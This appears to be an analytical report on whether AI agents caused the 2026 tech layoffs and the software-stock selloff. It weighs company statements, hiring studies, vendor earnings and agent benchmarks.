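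People in the Korean software industry made more modest claims. One told The Asia Business Daily that AI tools had reduced the need for entry-level developers. That is plausible, but it concerns coding tools that are older than Cowork. Another told Digital Today that similar services already existed and that "the impact felt in the field is not large". The South Korean outlet Bloomingbit described opinion as split between people who saw the start of a structural change and people who saw excessive fear.

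Some reports attributed the layoffs to the cost of AI rather than its abilities. The Financial News' *Major US companies plan to cut 52,000 jobs* (2026), another Korean report, cited the Financial Times on layoffs announced in a single week at the end of January. The companies attributed the cuts to an uncertain economy and the need to raise money for AI investment. Amazon's 16,000 job cuts and the 30,000 at the delivery company UPS probably make up most of the 52,000. UPS was winding down its work for Amazon, once its largest customer, a change unrelated to AI agents.

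American employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January, the most for that month since 2009, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026). TechTarget's *Tech sector layoffs explained* (2026) reports that 22,291 of them were in technology, so about four fifths of the cuts were in other industries.

### Which companies named AI?

| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason the company gave |
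|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28 January | About 16,000 | About 5% of corporate staff | Fewer layers of management, less bureaucracy |
| Block | 26 February | More than 4,000 | About 40% | Smaller teams can do more with AI tools |
| Atlassian | 11 March | About 1,600 | About 10% | Different skills needed, money for AI and sales |

Beth Galetti, who runs Amazon's personnel department, wrote to employees that many teams had finished reorganising in October but others had needed until January (Amazon, 2026). She didn't mention AI in the message. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been calling for a flatter organisation since 2024, and the two rounds of layoffs together cut 30,000 jobs, close to 10% of corporate staff, according to HR Dive.

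Reporters linked Amazon's layoffs to AI, though Amazon itself didn't do so in January. Retail TouchPoints said in the headline of *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs* (2026) that AI was driving the change. Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, put Amazon first in a list of layoffs at companies that had "explicitly pointed to" AI investment. Amazon may still have had AI in mind, since it spends heavily on it.

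Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, did cite AI as a reason for its layoffs. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that a "significantly smaller team" could "do more and do it better" with the tools the company was building. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block was doing well financially, as its gross profit had grown 24% from a year earlier and it raised its forecasts for 2026.

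Atlassian gave two reasons for its layoffs. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff that AI had changed which skills the company needed and how many people it needed in certain areas, UC Today reported. Atlassian also wanted the savings to pay for AI development and for selling to large companies.

### Four explanations for the layoffs

If agents had already taken over the work, companies should have measured the gains before cutting jobs, and the cuts should match those gains. If managers were acting on what they expected agents to do, they would have cut more than the gains justified, and some would later have to rehire. If falling share prices forced the cuts, the companies whose shares had fallen furthest should have cut most. If companies were moving money from wages to AI equipment, the big cuts should have come at those building data centres. If they were correcting earlier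 overhiring, the big cuts should have come at those that had grown fastest during the pandemic. In both of these last cases, the cuts should not have depended on what work the staff did.

Block has the best evidence of real gains. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) quotes its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, as saying that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September. Block had been using its own agent, Goose, for about 18 months. Its developers had built a lending-risk model in a fraction of the three months that used to take.

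Those gains are too small to explain the layoffs. If each engineer produces 40% more, a company can get the same output with 29% fewer engineers. Block cut about 40% of its whole staff, many of whom don't write software, and it expected gross profit to grow 18% in 2026. If its engineering work grew at the same rate, the productivity gain would justify cutting only 16% of its engineers.

Dorsey later described how the executives had arrived at the number, Fortune (2026) reported in April. They asked how few people they needed to keep the service running and satisfy regulators, and then how few could meet the company's promises to investors while also rebuilding it around AI. An overstaffed company asking those questions would find it could manage with fewer people even without agents.

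Dorsey admitted that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because Square and Cash App had separate organisations, but said the company corrected that structure in 2024. Ahuja also rejected overhiring as the explanation and pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019, reached $1 million in 2025 and should reach $2 million in 2026. That figure is weak evidence because it rises whenever a company cuts staff without losing business. If Block earned its 2026 target with its old staff of 10,000, the figure would be about $1.2 million, so most of the expected increase comes from the layoffs.

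Block had also been cutting jobs and restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). The February layoffs seem to have resulted from real gains from AI, further gains that managers expected, and an older effort to shrink the company. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the day after the announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reported, though the higher profit forecast must have helped. Other chief executives could see that announcing layoffs and crediting AI had not hurt Block's share price.

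Atlassian is the clearest case of a company under pressure from the selloff itself. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). Software companies often pay staff partly in shares. An employee owed $100,000 in shares gets 1,000 of them at $100 each but 2,000 at $50, so existing shareholders give up twice as much of the company to pay the same person. Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. Investors' fear of agents may therefore have led Atlassian to cut jobs before any agent could do the work.

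Falling share prices can't explain Amazon's layoffs, which began before the selloff and had a different stated purpose. They are also a poor explanation for the layoffs at Block, whose shares had been lagging since long before the selloff.

### Paying for data centres

The layoffs continued after March. By 23 April about 98 technology companies had laid off more than 92,000 people in 2026, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff, compared with 124,201 in all of 2025. Meta cut about 10% of its roughly 78,000 staff that spring, according to 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

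An article from the University of Sydney (2026) distinguished between companies that need fewer people because of AI and companies that dismiss people to pay for it, using Meta as an example. Meta was then reportedly planning to cut up to 20% of its staff while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. On this view, savings from the layoffs were helping to fund an uncertain investment in AI.

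The savings would have made little difference to that bet. If each employee cost Meta $400,000 a year, cutting 20% of the staff would save about $6.2 billion a year, or 1% of the $600 billion. That can still reassure shareholders worried about the spending, which may have been reason enough for the layoffs. Meta's use of agents also can't be ruled out as a cause. 鲍 reported that about 60,000 Meta employees had used Claude Code earlier in the year, so the company had at least tried agents on a large scale.

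In July, The Financial News (2026) reported a restructuring at Microsoft and said analysts saw technology companies trying to spend more on AI while cutting costs. Microsoft's Xbox games business had also gained less than the company hoped from buying Activision Blizzard in 2023.

### Did companies that gained from agents hire less?

Companies choose how to explain their layoffs, so their statements are a poor test of these explanations. In November, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used 34.8 million American job advertisements instead, matching them to 1,784 listed companies. Three of the four economists who wrote it also wrote the study of AI model releases and share prices discussed earlier.

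To measure agent use, the researchers again took records from OpenRouter, but counted only responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. They then estimated this relation for each company over 26 weeks:

weekly share return = a + b × growth in agent use + c × market return

Shares of companies with a high b tend to do better in weeks when agent use grows quickly. These companies were also more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, which suggests that b partly reflects whether a company was adopting them.

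The researchers compared companies in the same industry, allowing for differences such as size and recent share performance. A company whose b was one standard deviation above average, higher than about five in six companies, increased its advertisements by 2.11% less over the following six months than a company with an average b, and by 3.20% less over nine.

They also did an event study around the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's programming agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's b just before the release so that later share prices couldn't affect it. In the months before the release, there was no clear relation between b and job advertising. Over the six months after it, job advertisements grew 4.73% less for each additional standard deviation of b. The estimate falls to 4.15% after allowing for how the shares responded to AI use in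 general, or about 82 fewer advertisements for an average company that would otherwise have placed about 2,000.

| Advertisements for | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Non-senior jobs | -4.54% |
| Senior jobs | -0.39%, not statistically significant |
| Jobs asking for less than six years' experience | -4.87% |

Nearly all the decline was in jobs for less experienced people, as the Korean developers had said. Advertised wages did not fall, and advertisements that asked applicants to use AI tools changed little.

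The companies that advertised fewer jobs were those whose shares tended to rise as agent use grew, which fits poorly with the idea that falling share prices caused the job cuts. Borri and colleagues also cite Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026), who found that companies whose products were easy to deliver digitally did worse around the release of Cowork's plugins. Together the studies suggest that better agents led investors to sell shares in companies whose products agents might replace, and led companies that could use agents to hire fewer people. Some software companies belong to both groups, and companies that hire less also buy fewer software seats.

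The study can't show whether agents were already doing the missing employees' work or managers only expected them to, but the timing gives some support to the second explanation. The gap in job advertising was largest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and had narrowed to 5.4% by June, while agent use recorded by OpenRouter grew thirteenfold. If companies had reduced hiring only as agents took over the work, the gap should have widened. But the monthly estimates are imprecise, and much of OpenRouter's growth may have come from new customers rather than from these companies.

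The effect is also small compared with a layoff like Block's, and the researchers studied job advertisements, not dismissals. Over the nine months after the release, advertisements were only 1.33% below their earlier level at the quarter of companies with the highest b, and 7.10% above it at the quarter with the lowest. Hiring at the first group had mostly stopped growing. This fits with Citadel Securities' finding early in the year that advertisements for software engineers were up 11%, because the total can rise while some companies hold back.

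### How many lost jobs could a finding of no effect hide?

Most studies that compare occupations have found no clear fall in employment where AI can do more of the work. These studies could still have missed some job losses, although readers often take them to mean that AI has eliminated few jobs. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large the missed losses could be.

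American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. They reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in that age group, which is about 150 million people, would be 1.4% to 2.2% lower, a loss of two to three million jobs.

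Meng and Chen then asked whether the employment data rule out such a loss. If people in one occupation use AI for 10% of their hours and employers convert all the saved time into job cuts, employment there should fall about 3.5% relative to an occupation that doesn't use AI. Meng and Chen reworked a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and the margin of error in their version allows a fall of up to 3.8%. A second comparison allows slightly more. The data are therefore consistent both with no job losses and with employers having cut every job that the saved time would permit.

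The technology layoffs are far too small to show up in such data. Even if all 92,000 people dismissed by late April had worked in the United States, they would be about 0.06% of employed people there.

On the same assumptions, the null results do rule out the possibility that employers across the economy cut twice as many jobs as the saved time would justify. Managers at Block may have cut jobs well ahead of their gains, but there is no sign that most employers did, or that anything like the mass unemployment in Citrini's memo had begun. The calculation assumes that people in each occupation use AI in proportion to how much of their work it can do, which may be wrong. Meng and Chen also settled some details of the method after seeing the results.

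Studies of young workers have found clearer declines. Meng and Chen cite one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind. Tucker found a decline of 12.4% among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rate policy.

The first of these declines partly predates generative AI, and it shrinks when the researchers control for education. In Denmark, young workers did not fare worse in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, which is hard to explain if AI was doing their jobs. Meng and Chen also found similar declines around the American recessions of 2001 and 2008. Nervous employers tend to stop hiring beginners first, and in early 2026 they had tariffs and an uncertain economy to worry about as well as AI agents.

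## Have businesses replaced their software with agents?

Few businesses had replaced their main software with agents by December 2026. Salesforce and ServiceNow were selling more than they had a year earlier, and Salesforce said its customers were leaving at close to the lowest rate in its history. Many companies had begun to build small tools they might once have bought, but nobody had measured how much revenue this cost the vendors.

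### Did customers leave?

Salesforce's reported revenue grew faster after Cowork's launch than before it, but part of the increase came from an acquisition. Revenue for August to October 2025 was $10.3 billion, up 9% on a year earlier (Salesforce, 2025). In the same months of 2026 it was $11.6 billion, up 13%, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Between those two quarters, Salesforce bought Informatica, a data management company, which brought in $470 million of the later quarter's revenue. Excluding Informatica's revenue also lowers growth for May to July 2026 from 11% to 6%, based on figures Salesforce (2026) published in August.

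| Quarter | Reported revenue growth | Growth without Informatica |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 9% | 9% |
| May to July 2026 | 11% | 6% |
| August to October 2026 | 13% | 8% to 9% |

Even the last figure slightly overstates the growth of Salesforce's older business, because the company completed its purchase of Fin, a customer service start-up, during that quarter. The older business was growing about as fast as before Cowork, or a little more slowly.

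That rules out a mass departure, but revenue reacts slowly because customers who have lost interest keep paying until their contracts end. Seats and renewals should show trouble sooner. On Salesforce's August results call, Benioff told analysts that seats had grown over the year for its sales and service programs and Slack, and that attrition, the rate at which customers leave, was "near its lowest level ever" (Salesforce, 2026).

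This is the most direct evidence against the fear of lost seats, but Benioff gave no numbers, and a total doesn't show cuts by individual customers. Salesforce had just completed a multibillion-dollar expansion of its contract with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and one contract of that size could offset small seat cuts at many other companies.

It was also early to judge. If renewals are spread evenly, just over half of customers on one-year contracts had come up for renewal between Cowork's launch and the end of July, and fewer than one in five of those on three-year contracts. Salesforce said its contracts were getting longer, which suggests that customers expect to keep using its products but also delays when they can drop seats. In December Benioff described seats as "durable" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), which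 could mean slow growth, no growth or even a small decline.

ServiceNow is a good second test because its customers use its software to handle requests for IT support, a job that agents do fairly well. Its subscription revenue grew 21.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (ServiceNow, 2025) and 22% in the first quarter of 2026, but the shares had their worst day ever after the 2026 results. According to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Stock Has Worst Day Ever on Disappointing Sales* (2026), the company said that the war in the Middle East had delayed several large deals, and that growth would have been almost a percentage point higher without the delays.

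Fortune (2026) reported that by July, ServiceNow's shares had fallen about a third since January, although its revenue was still growing at more than 20% a year. On the day its results were due, but before they came out, the shares fell another 6.5% after a report that OpenAI was planning a product for large companies. Investors were evidently not reacting to a loss of customers, since there was no sign of one in ServiceNow's revenue.

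If Intuit's customers were switching to AI models, the change should appear first in TurboTax, because taxpayers choose their software each year and have little data to move. TurboTax units fell 2%, which is too little to show that people were switching, and QuickBooks was still growing in November.

Profit forecasts for the whole sector also improved. Jose reported that expected profit growth for 2026 rose from 13.8% to 20.6%. Analysts raise forecasts when companies earn more than expected, so the increase is good evidence that agents did not cause serious losses that year. It is weaker evidence about companies that charge per user, because the sector total also includes Microsoft and makers of security software.

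Some of the sector's profit didn't come from selling software. Salesforce's net income for May to July was $3.53 billion, 87% more than a year earlier, but it included a $2.61 billion pre-tax gain on investments. Most of that gain came from its stake in Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). Profit from Salesforce's own operations was flat at $2.33 billion. If forecasters counted such gains, the rising value of Anthropic, the company that had frightened software investors, accounted for part of the improvement in software earnings.

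### How much did Salesforce earn from its own agents?

Salesforce sells agents under the name Agentforce. They answer customers' questions, follow up sales leads and do similar work using the records a company already keeps in Salesforce. Investors watched Agentforce's revenue closely because it could show whether a vendor that lost per-user subscriptions could replace that revenue by selling agents.

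In August that revenue passed $1.5 billion a year, up more than 240%. This figure is "annual recurring revenue", the amount customers would pay over a year if their current subscriptions continued. It equals about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expected for the year. Salesforce had just started including revenue from Slackbot, an assistant inside Slack, and Headless 360, which lets people and agents use Salesforce without opening its screens. Some of the increase from about $1.2 billion three months earlier may therefore be revenue that Salesforce had previously counted elsewhere.

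At the reported growth rate, Agentforce added about $1.1 billion over the year, or roughly 2.5% of Salesforce's annual revenue. Since total growth without Informatica was 6%, everything else may have grown by only about 4%. This calculation is rough because a customer who moves to a more expensive edition that includes agents pays a single bill, and Salesforce has to decide how much of it to count as agent revenue.

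On 2 December Salesforce stopped publishing its AI revenue and instead reported how many tasks its agents had completed, 7.2 billion in the quarter (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). It also revised the previous quarter's total from 3.2 billion to 4 billion, so it had changed how it counted tasks.

Agent revenue of $1.5 billion a year for 4 billion tasks a quarter works out to about nine cents per task. At that rate, 7.2 billion tasks a quarter would have brought in about $2.7 billion a year, and Salesforce had no obvious reason not to disclose that. Customers were probably paying less per task, or the agents were doing more small tasks that bring in little money.

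An innocent explanation for dropping the figure is that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in ordinary licences, which makes it somewhat arbitrary to call part of the price agent revenue. Salesforce (2026) regrouped its revenue into two broad categories for the new financial year because, it said, Agentforce had become part of every application. In September it removed "Agentforce" from the names of its top products, restoring the name Sales Cloud, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026).

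Semafor, which first noticed that the figure was missing, pointed out that companies usually drop a measure when it no longer makes them look good. As Faisal notes, this doesn't prove agent revenue fell. But outsiders can no longer check whether customers are paying for agents in addition to seats or instead of them.

Salesforce's forecast the same day disappointed investors. The company expected revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for November to January, 8% to 10% more than a year earlier but below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected. It also expected growth in contracted revenue for the following 12 months to slow from 14% to 9%, while analysts had hoped for 11%.

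Much of that slowdown comes from the comparison quarter, which now includes most of Informatica's sales because Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in November 2025. The acquisition therefore adds little to growth. Revenue growth of 8% to 10% is close to what Salesforce had just achieved without Informatica, though about one percentage point of it may come from Fin and Contentful, another company Salesforce was buying.

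Analysts knew about Informatica, however, and the middle of the revenue forecast was still about $125 million below their estimate. Salesforce attributed only about $50 million in lost revenue to exchange rates. The forecast therefore suggests slightly weaker demand, but we can't tell from it whether customers were using agents instead, cutting budgets or buying from a rival.

### Why did Anthropic work with the companies it threatened?

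With the partnerships that Anthropic announced on 24 February, Cowork began connecting directly to other companies' software through new plugins instead of bypassing it. An employee could, for example, ask Claude to prepare a contract and send it through Docusign for signature. Companies also gained more control over how their staff used the plugins, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

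Anthropic and the software vendors both had reasons to cooperate. Claude can't tell a salesperson which customers to call unless it can read the customer records, and Anthropic would have needed years to persuade companies to move those records to a new system. The vendors could not stop their customers from using Claude, but by cooperating they could at least keep it working inside their software.

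In August Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce. Millward (2026) reported in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* that the first Claudeforce product, a plugin for Claude, has 37 ready-made skills for sales work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his chief commercial officer had asked Claude for the biggest accounts Anthropic was trying to win and the risks of each. The data came from Salesforce, he said, but "the conversation, the interaction, that comes through Claude". In December Salesforce announced a similar plugin for ChatGPT, and it already had one for Microsoft's Copilot.

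Benioff said that outside agents' use of Salesforce had risen sixfold, and took this as proof that agents would not kill applications. He was right that the agents were not bypassing Salesforce, but their use of it would also rise if people worked through agents instead of Salesforce's own interface and Salesforce became the database behind them. Benioff described staff at one customer, Athena Health, who get answers from Salesforce's data "without ever opening a browser".

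Whether this hurts Salesforce depends on what it can charge for access by outside agents. It earns something from that access, since it counts Headless 360 as part of its agent revenue. Millward also reported that half of the company's recent AI bookings came from customers who wanted more use or more credits. Calls from outside agents rose sixfold, but revenue from them may not have risen as much, and Salesforce hasn't said how much they bring in.

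Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter, slightly more than Salesforce's $11.3 billion for May to July. If most of that money had come out of existing software budgets, vendors as large as Salesforce and ServiceNow should have begun to shrink. Much of it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from budgets for hiring or contractors. Software vendors might still have grown faster if their customers hadn't also been paying Anthropic.

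AI companies also buy ordinary business software. Benioff said that nine of the ten leading AI companies use Salesforce and Slack, and that their spending had risen 435% in a year. The percentage means little without the starting amount, especially as these companies were growing fast. But Anthropic pays for Salesforce, even though few companies are better able to write their own customer database with coding agents.

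### Do companies build their own software?

Benioff also invited a Salesforce customer, David Friedberg, who runs the plant-breeding company Ohalo, to the August call. Friedberg had spent months trying to adapt another vendor's customer database. He used AI to write his own over a weekend, but quickly saw how much work it would take to maintain it, manage accounts and keep it secure. Ohalo then bought Salesforce, and one employee set it up in under a month using Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

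Friedberg is a friend of Benioff's and spoke at an event meant to reassure investors, so his praise for Salesforce is weak evidence. His comments on other vendors are more interesting because they didn't help his host. He said Ohalo had replaced all the industry-specific software it used to buy with software it writes itself. He still expected a SaaSpocalypse "with a lowercase S" for companies that sell such specialised tools. Klotz similarly predicted that customers will keep the core systems and replace the pieces around them.

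The company that makes Cursor replaced a product too. In December 2025, its vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, wrote that it had stopped paying for Sanity, a program for managing website content, and built its own setup. This saves it tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Sanity's spokesman, Knut Melvær, replied that the replacement couldn't easily match some features, such as those that help people work together. He may be right, but that matters only if the customer needs those features.

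A few examples can't show how common this is. *The Customer Is the Builder*, by Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) of the University of Utah, uses public data to examine each step by which better coding agents could lead customers to stop buying software: whether agents had become more capable, whether people were writing more software, whether that software competed with paid products, and whether customers were switching.

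Choosing between buying and building software means comparing the full cost of each. A buyer pays the subscription and also has to connect the product to other systems, administer it and accept being tied to the vendor. A builder pays to write, check, host and maintain the program and to move the data, and should add the likely cost of any failures. The customer only has to replace the functions it uses, which may be a small part of the product.

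Suppose a department has 50 seats of a screen recorder at $15 a month, which costs $27,000 over three years. An employee could build a replacement for $500 in model fees and $4,500 worth of time, including $1,500 for checking it. Maintenance takes five hours a month at $75 an hour, or $13,500 over three years. The total is $18,500, so building saves $8,500 before counting the cost of any failures. A department with ten seats pays only $5,400 for the subscription and should keep it. The vendor's larger customers have more reason to leave because the subscription cost rises with the number of users much more than the cost of building does.

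People were writing more software. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public code changes that credited an AI tool on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The total was almost 20 times that of a year earlier, and 87% of the changes credited Claude Code. The share of new projects described as an "open source alternative" also rose, from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest year.

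To see whether these projects threatened particular vendors, the researchers chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, before looking for replacements. They found 575 free projects that seemed to do the same main job as one of these products. This is an upper limit because a keyword search identified some of the matches. Only 45 projects met a stricter test. A third of the 575 were created after February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code.

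One group of programmers tried to copy 12 well-known programs at once, including Word, Excel and Photoshop. Their Craft suite reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, and at least 61% of the changes credited an AI tool. But by the project's own account, the typical program was only 50% ready for real work, so a company still couldn't have cancelled its Microsoft subscription.

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found a similar gap between writing code and finishing products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The download result is the most reassuring for vendors worried about cheaper rivals, because a new program that hardly anyone uses takes little revenue from them.

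### What did buyers say?

Surveys are the best evidence on tools that companies build for themselves, because most of those tools are never made public. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because its own staff could build a version with coding agents.

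That is a surprisingly high share so soon after Cowork's launch, but a company that pays for 300 programs and decides not to buy one small add-on counts the same as a company that turns down Salesforce. The survey also didn't cover how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked.

Salesforce's low attrition doesn't contradict the survey, because a company that never buys a product can't cancel it. Those lost sales would appear as weaker new business. But Salesforce said that growth in the annual value of its new orders, after subtracting cancellations, was the highest in four years. The lost sales were probably either small or mostly at other vendors.

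In a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 people who build software for their own organisations described its purpose. More than three quarters wrote small scripts, 63% wrote tools for their own team, and 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. Most of this software seems to do jobs that the organisations were not paying a vendor to do.

National statistics don't show American companies shifting from buying software to writing their own, but they are a poor test of the fear behind the selloff. Software that companies write for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. These figures end before Cowork's launch. They also value in-house software by what companies pay their programmers, so the total doesn't rise when a programmer on the same pay uses agents to write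 five tools instead of one.

Installation counts for some programs on Apple computers give more detail, though they cover only people who use Homebrew, a tool popular with programmers. AppFlowy, a free alternative to Notion, had 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, a free alternative to the developer tool Postman, reached 54% as many as Postman, but Postman's own installations more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. A free rival can evidently become popular without reducing installations of the paid product, at least while the market is growing.

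None of this evidence follows a single customer from building a tool to cancelling a subscription. Malo and colleagues say they don't know how often this happens or how much money vendors lose. To find out, researchers would have to record what a sample of companies pay for software, what tools they build, and whether they still use the tools a few years later.

### Did the agents stop improving?

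Agents improved substantially during 2026, so it is unlikely that software shares recovered because AI proved less capable than investors had feared. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

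Agents also became good at writing small applications. On Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether they can build a web application from a short description, the recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86% and 92%. The best agent scored only 20.68% on SaaSBench earlier in the year, but that test is very different. It requires a whole business system that starts up and runs without help, while Vibe Code Bench provides a prepared environment and a short list of requirements. The scores are also averages over many small checks, so an application can score 90% and still have a button that doesn't work.

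If better agents were enough to make customers leave, vendors should have been losing customers faster by the autumn than in the spring. Freelance marketplaces did lose customers. In its latest reported quarter, Fiverr, where people hire freelancers for small jobs such as logo design, had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier. Its managers partly blamed AI. At Upwork, which has larger projects, active clients fell 4.1%.

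Someone who hires a designer on Fiverr can try an AI model the same afternoon, with no contract to wait out or records to move. A company that wants to leave Salesforce has to wait out its contract, move its records and retrain its staff. This difference suggests that the difficulty of switching protected software vendors more than the limits of agents did. Part of Fiverr's decline may have had other causes, since its shares were already falling before coding agents arrived.

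### Was the panic misguided or early?

Several commentators concluded during the recovery that investors had been wrong. In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques (2026), Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian called the selloff a misguided panic that had punished some of the companies most likely to gain from AI. They accept that many software companies are vulnerable, but argue that an agent trying to close a sale still has to look up the customer, record each conversation and store the contract somewhere, and for many large companies that place is Salesforce. They expect AI models to become cheap and interchangeable, while the data the models need becomes more valuable.

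This is a good argument against the idea that agents will make customer databases unnecessary, but it is less convincing about who will earn the money. The records belong to Salesforce's customers, who can take them elsewhere, so Salesforce is protected mainly by the cost of moving. If agents lower that cost, the data may become more valuable to customers but not to Salesforce. Another example given is Agentforce's growth to $1.5 billion, the figure that Salesforce stopped publishing three months later. The remaining examples, Booking and IBM, don't depend on selling seats to office workers, so they are weak evidence about the original fear.

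Henriques and his co-authors also reject the milder fear that vendors will have to spend more to win customers and will lose the power to raise prices. Salesforce's accounts support them on the first point. The company spent 34% of its revenue on sales and marketing from May to July, the same share as a year earlier. But the cost of providing its subscriptions, excluding accounting charges for acquired technology, rose from 15.4% of subscription revenue to 16.5%. The increase may be due to Informatica, or it may be an early sign of what AI models cost to run.

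The opposing view is that investors were right but too early. Brian Mulberry of Zacks expects the real test in the second half of 2027. Malo and colleagues reach a similar date using measurements by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on tasks and then tests which of them agents can complete. Since 2023, the length of task that the best agents complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days. If that continues, around September 2027 they will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month of work.

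But an agent that fails half the time needs close supervision, and few companies would trust it with payroll. For a success rate of 80%, the same projection gives a date between September 2028 and August 2030. The measurements end with models released in April 2026, and the researchers stress that they are extending a trend in test results, not predicting when customers will switch. If companies want reliable agents before they give up a vendor, the test may come later than Mulberry expects.

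Habits can change quickly once an alternative is good enough. Programmers asked about 113,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT but became much steeper after its release. Asking an AI model instead of a forum is free and needs nobody's approval, so a vendor with three-year contracts is unlikely to see the same collapse. The risk is greater for small tools that one employee can buy or cancel.

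Malo and colleagues suggest ways to tell which side was right. If their warning is right, the share of in-house builders who say they are replacing a paid vendor should be clearly above 18.6% by 2028. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should be losing seats or revenue, or cutting prices, compared with companies that sell less exposed products. If agents keep improving and none of this happens, the researchers write, their warning is wrong in its strong form, and customers were paying for much more than the code.
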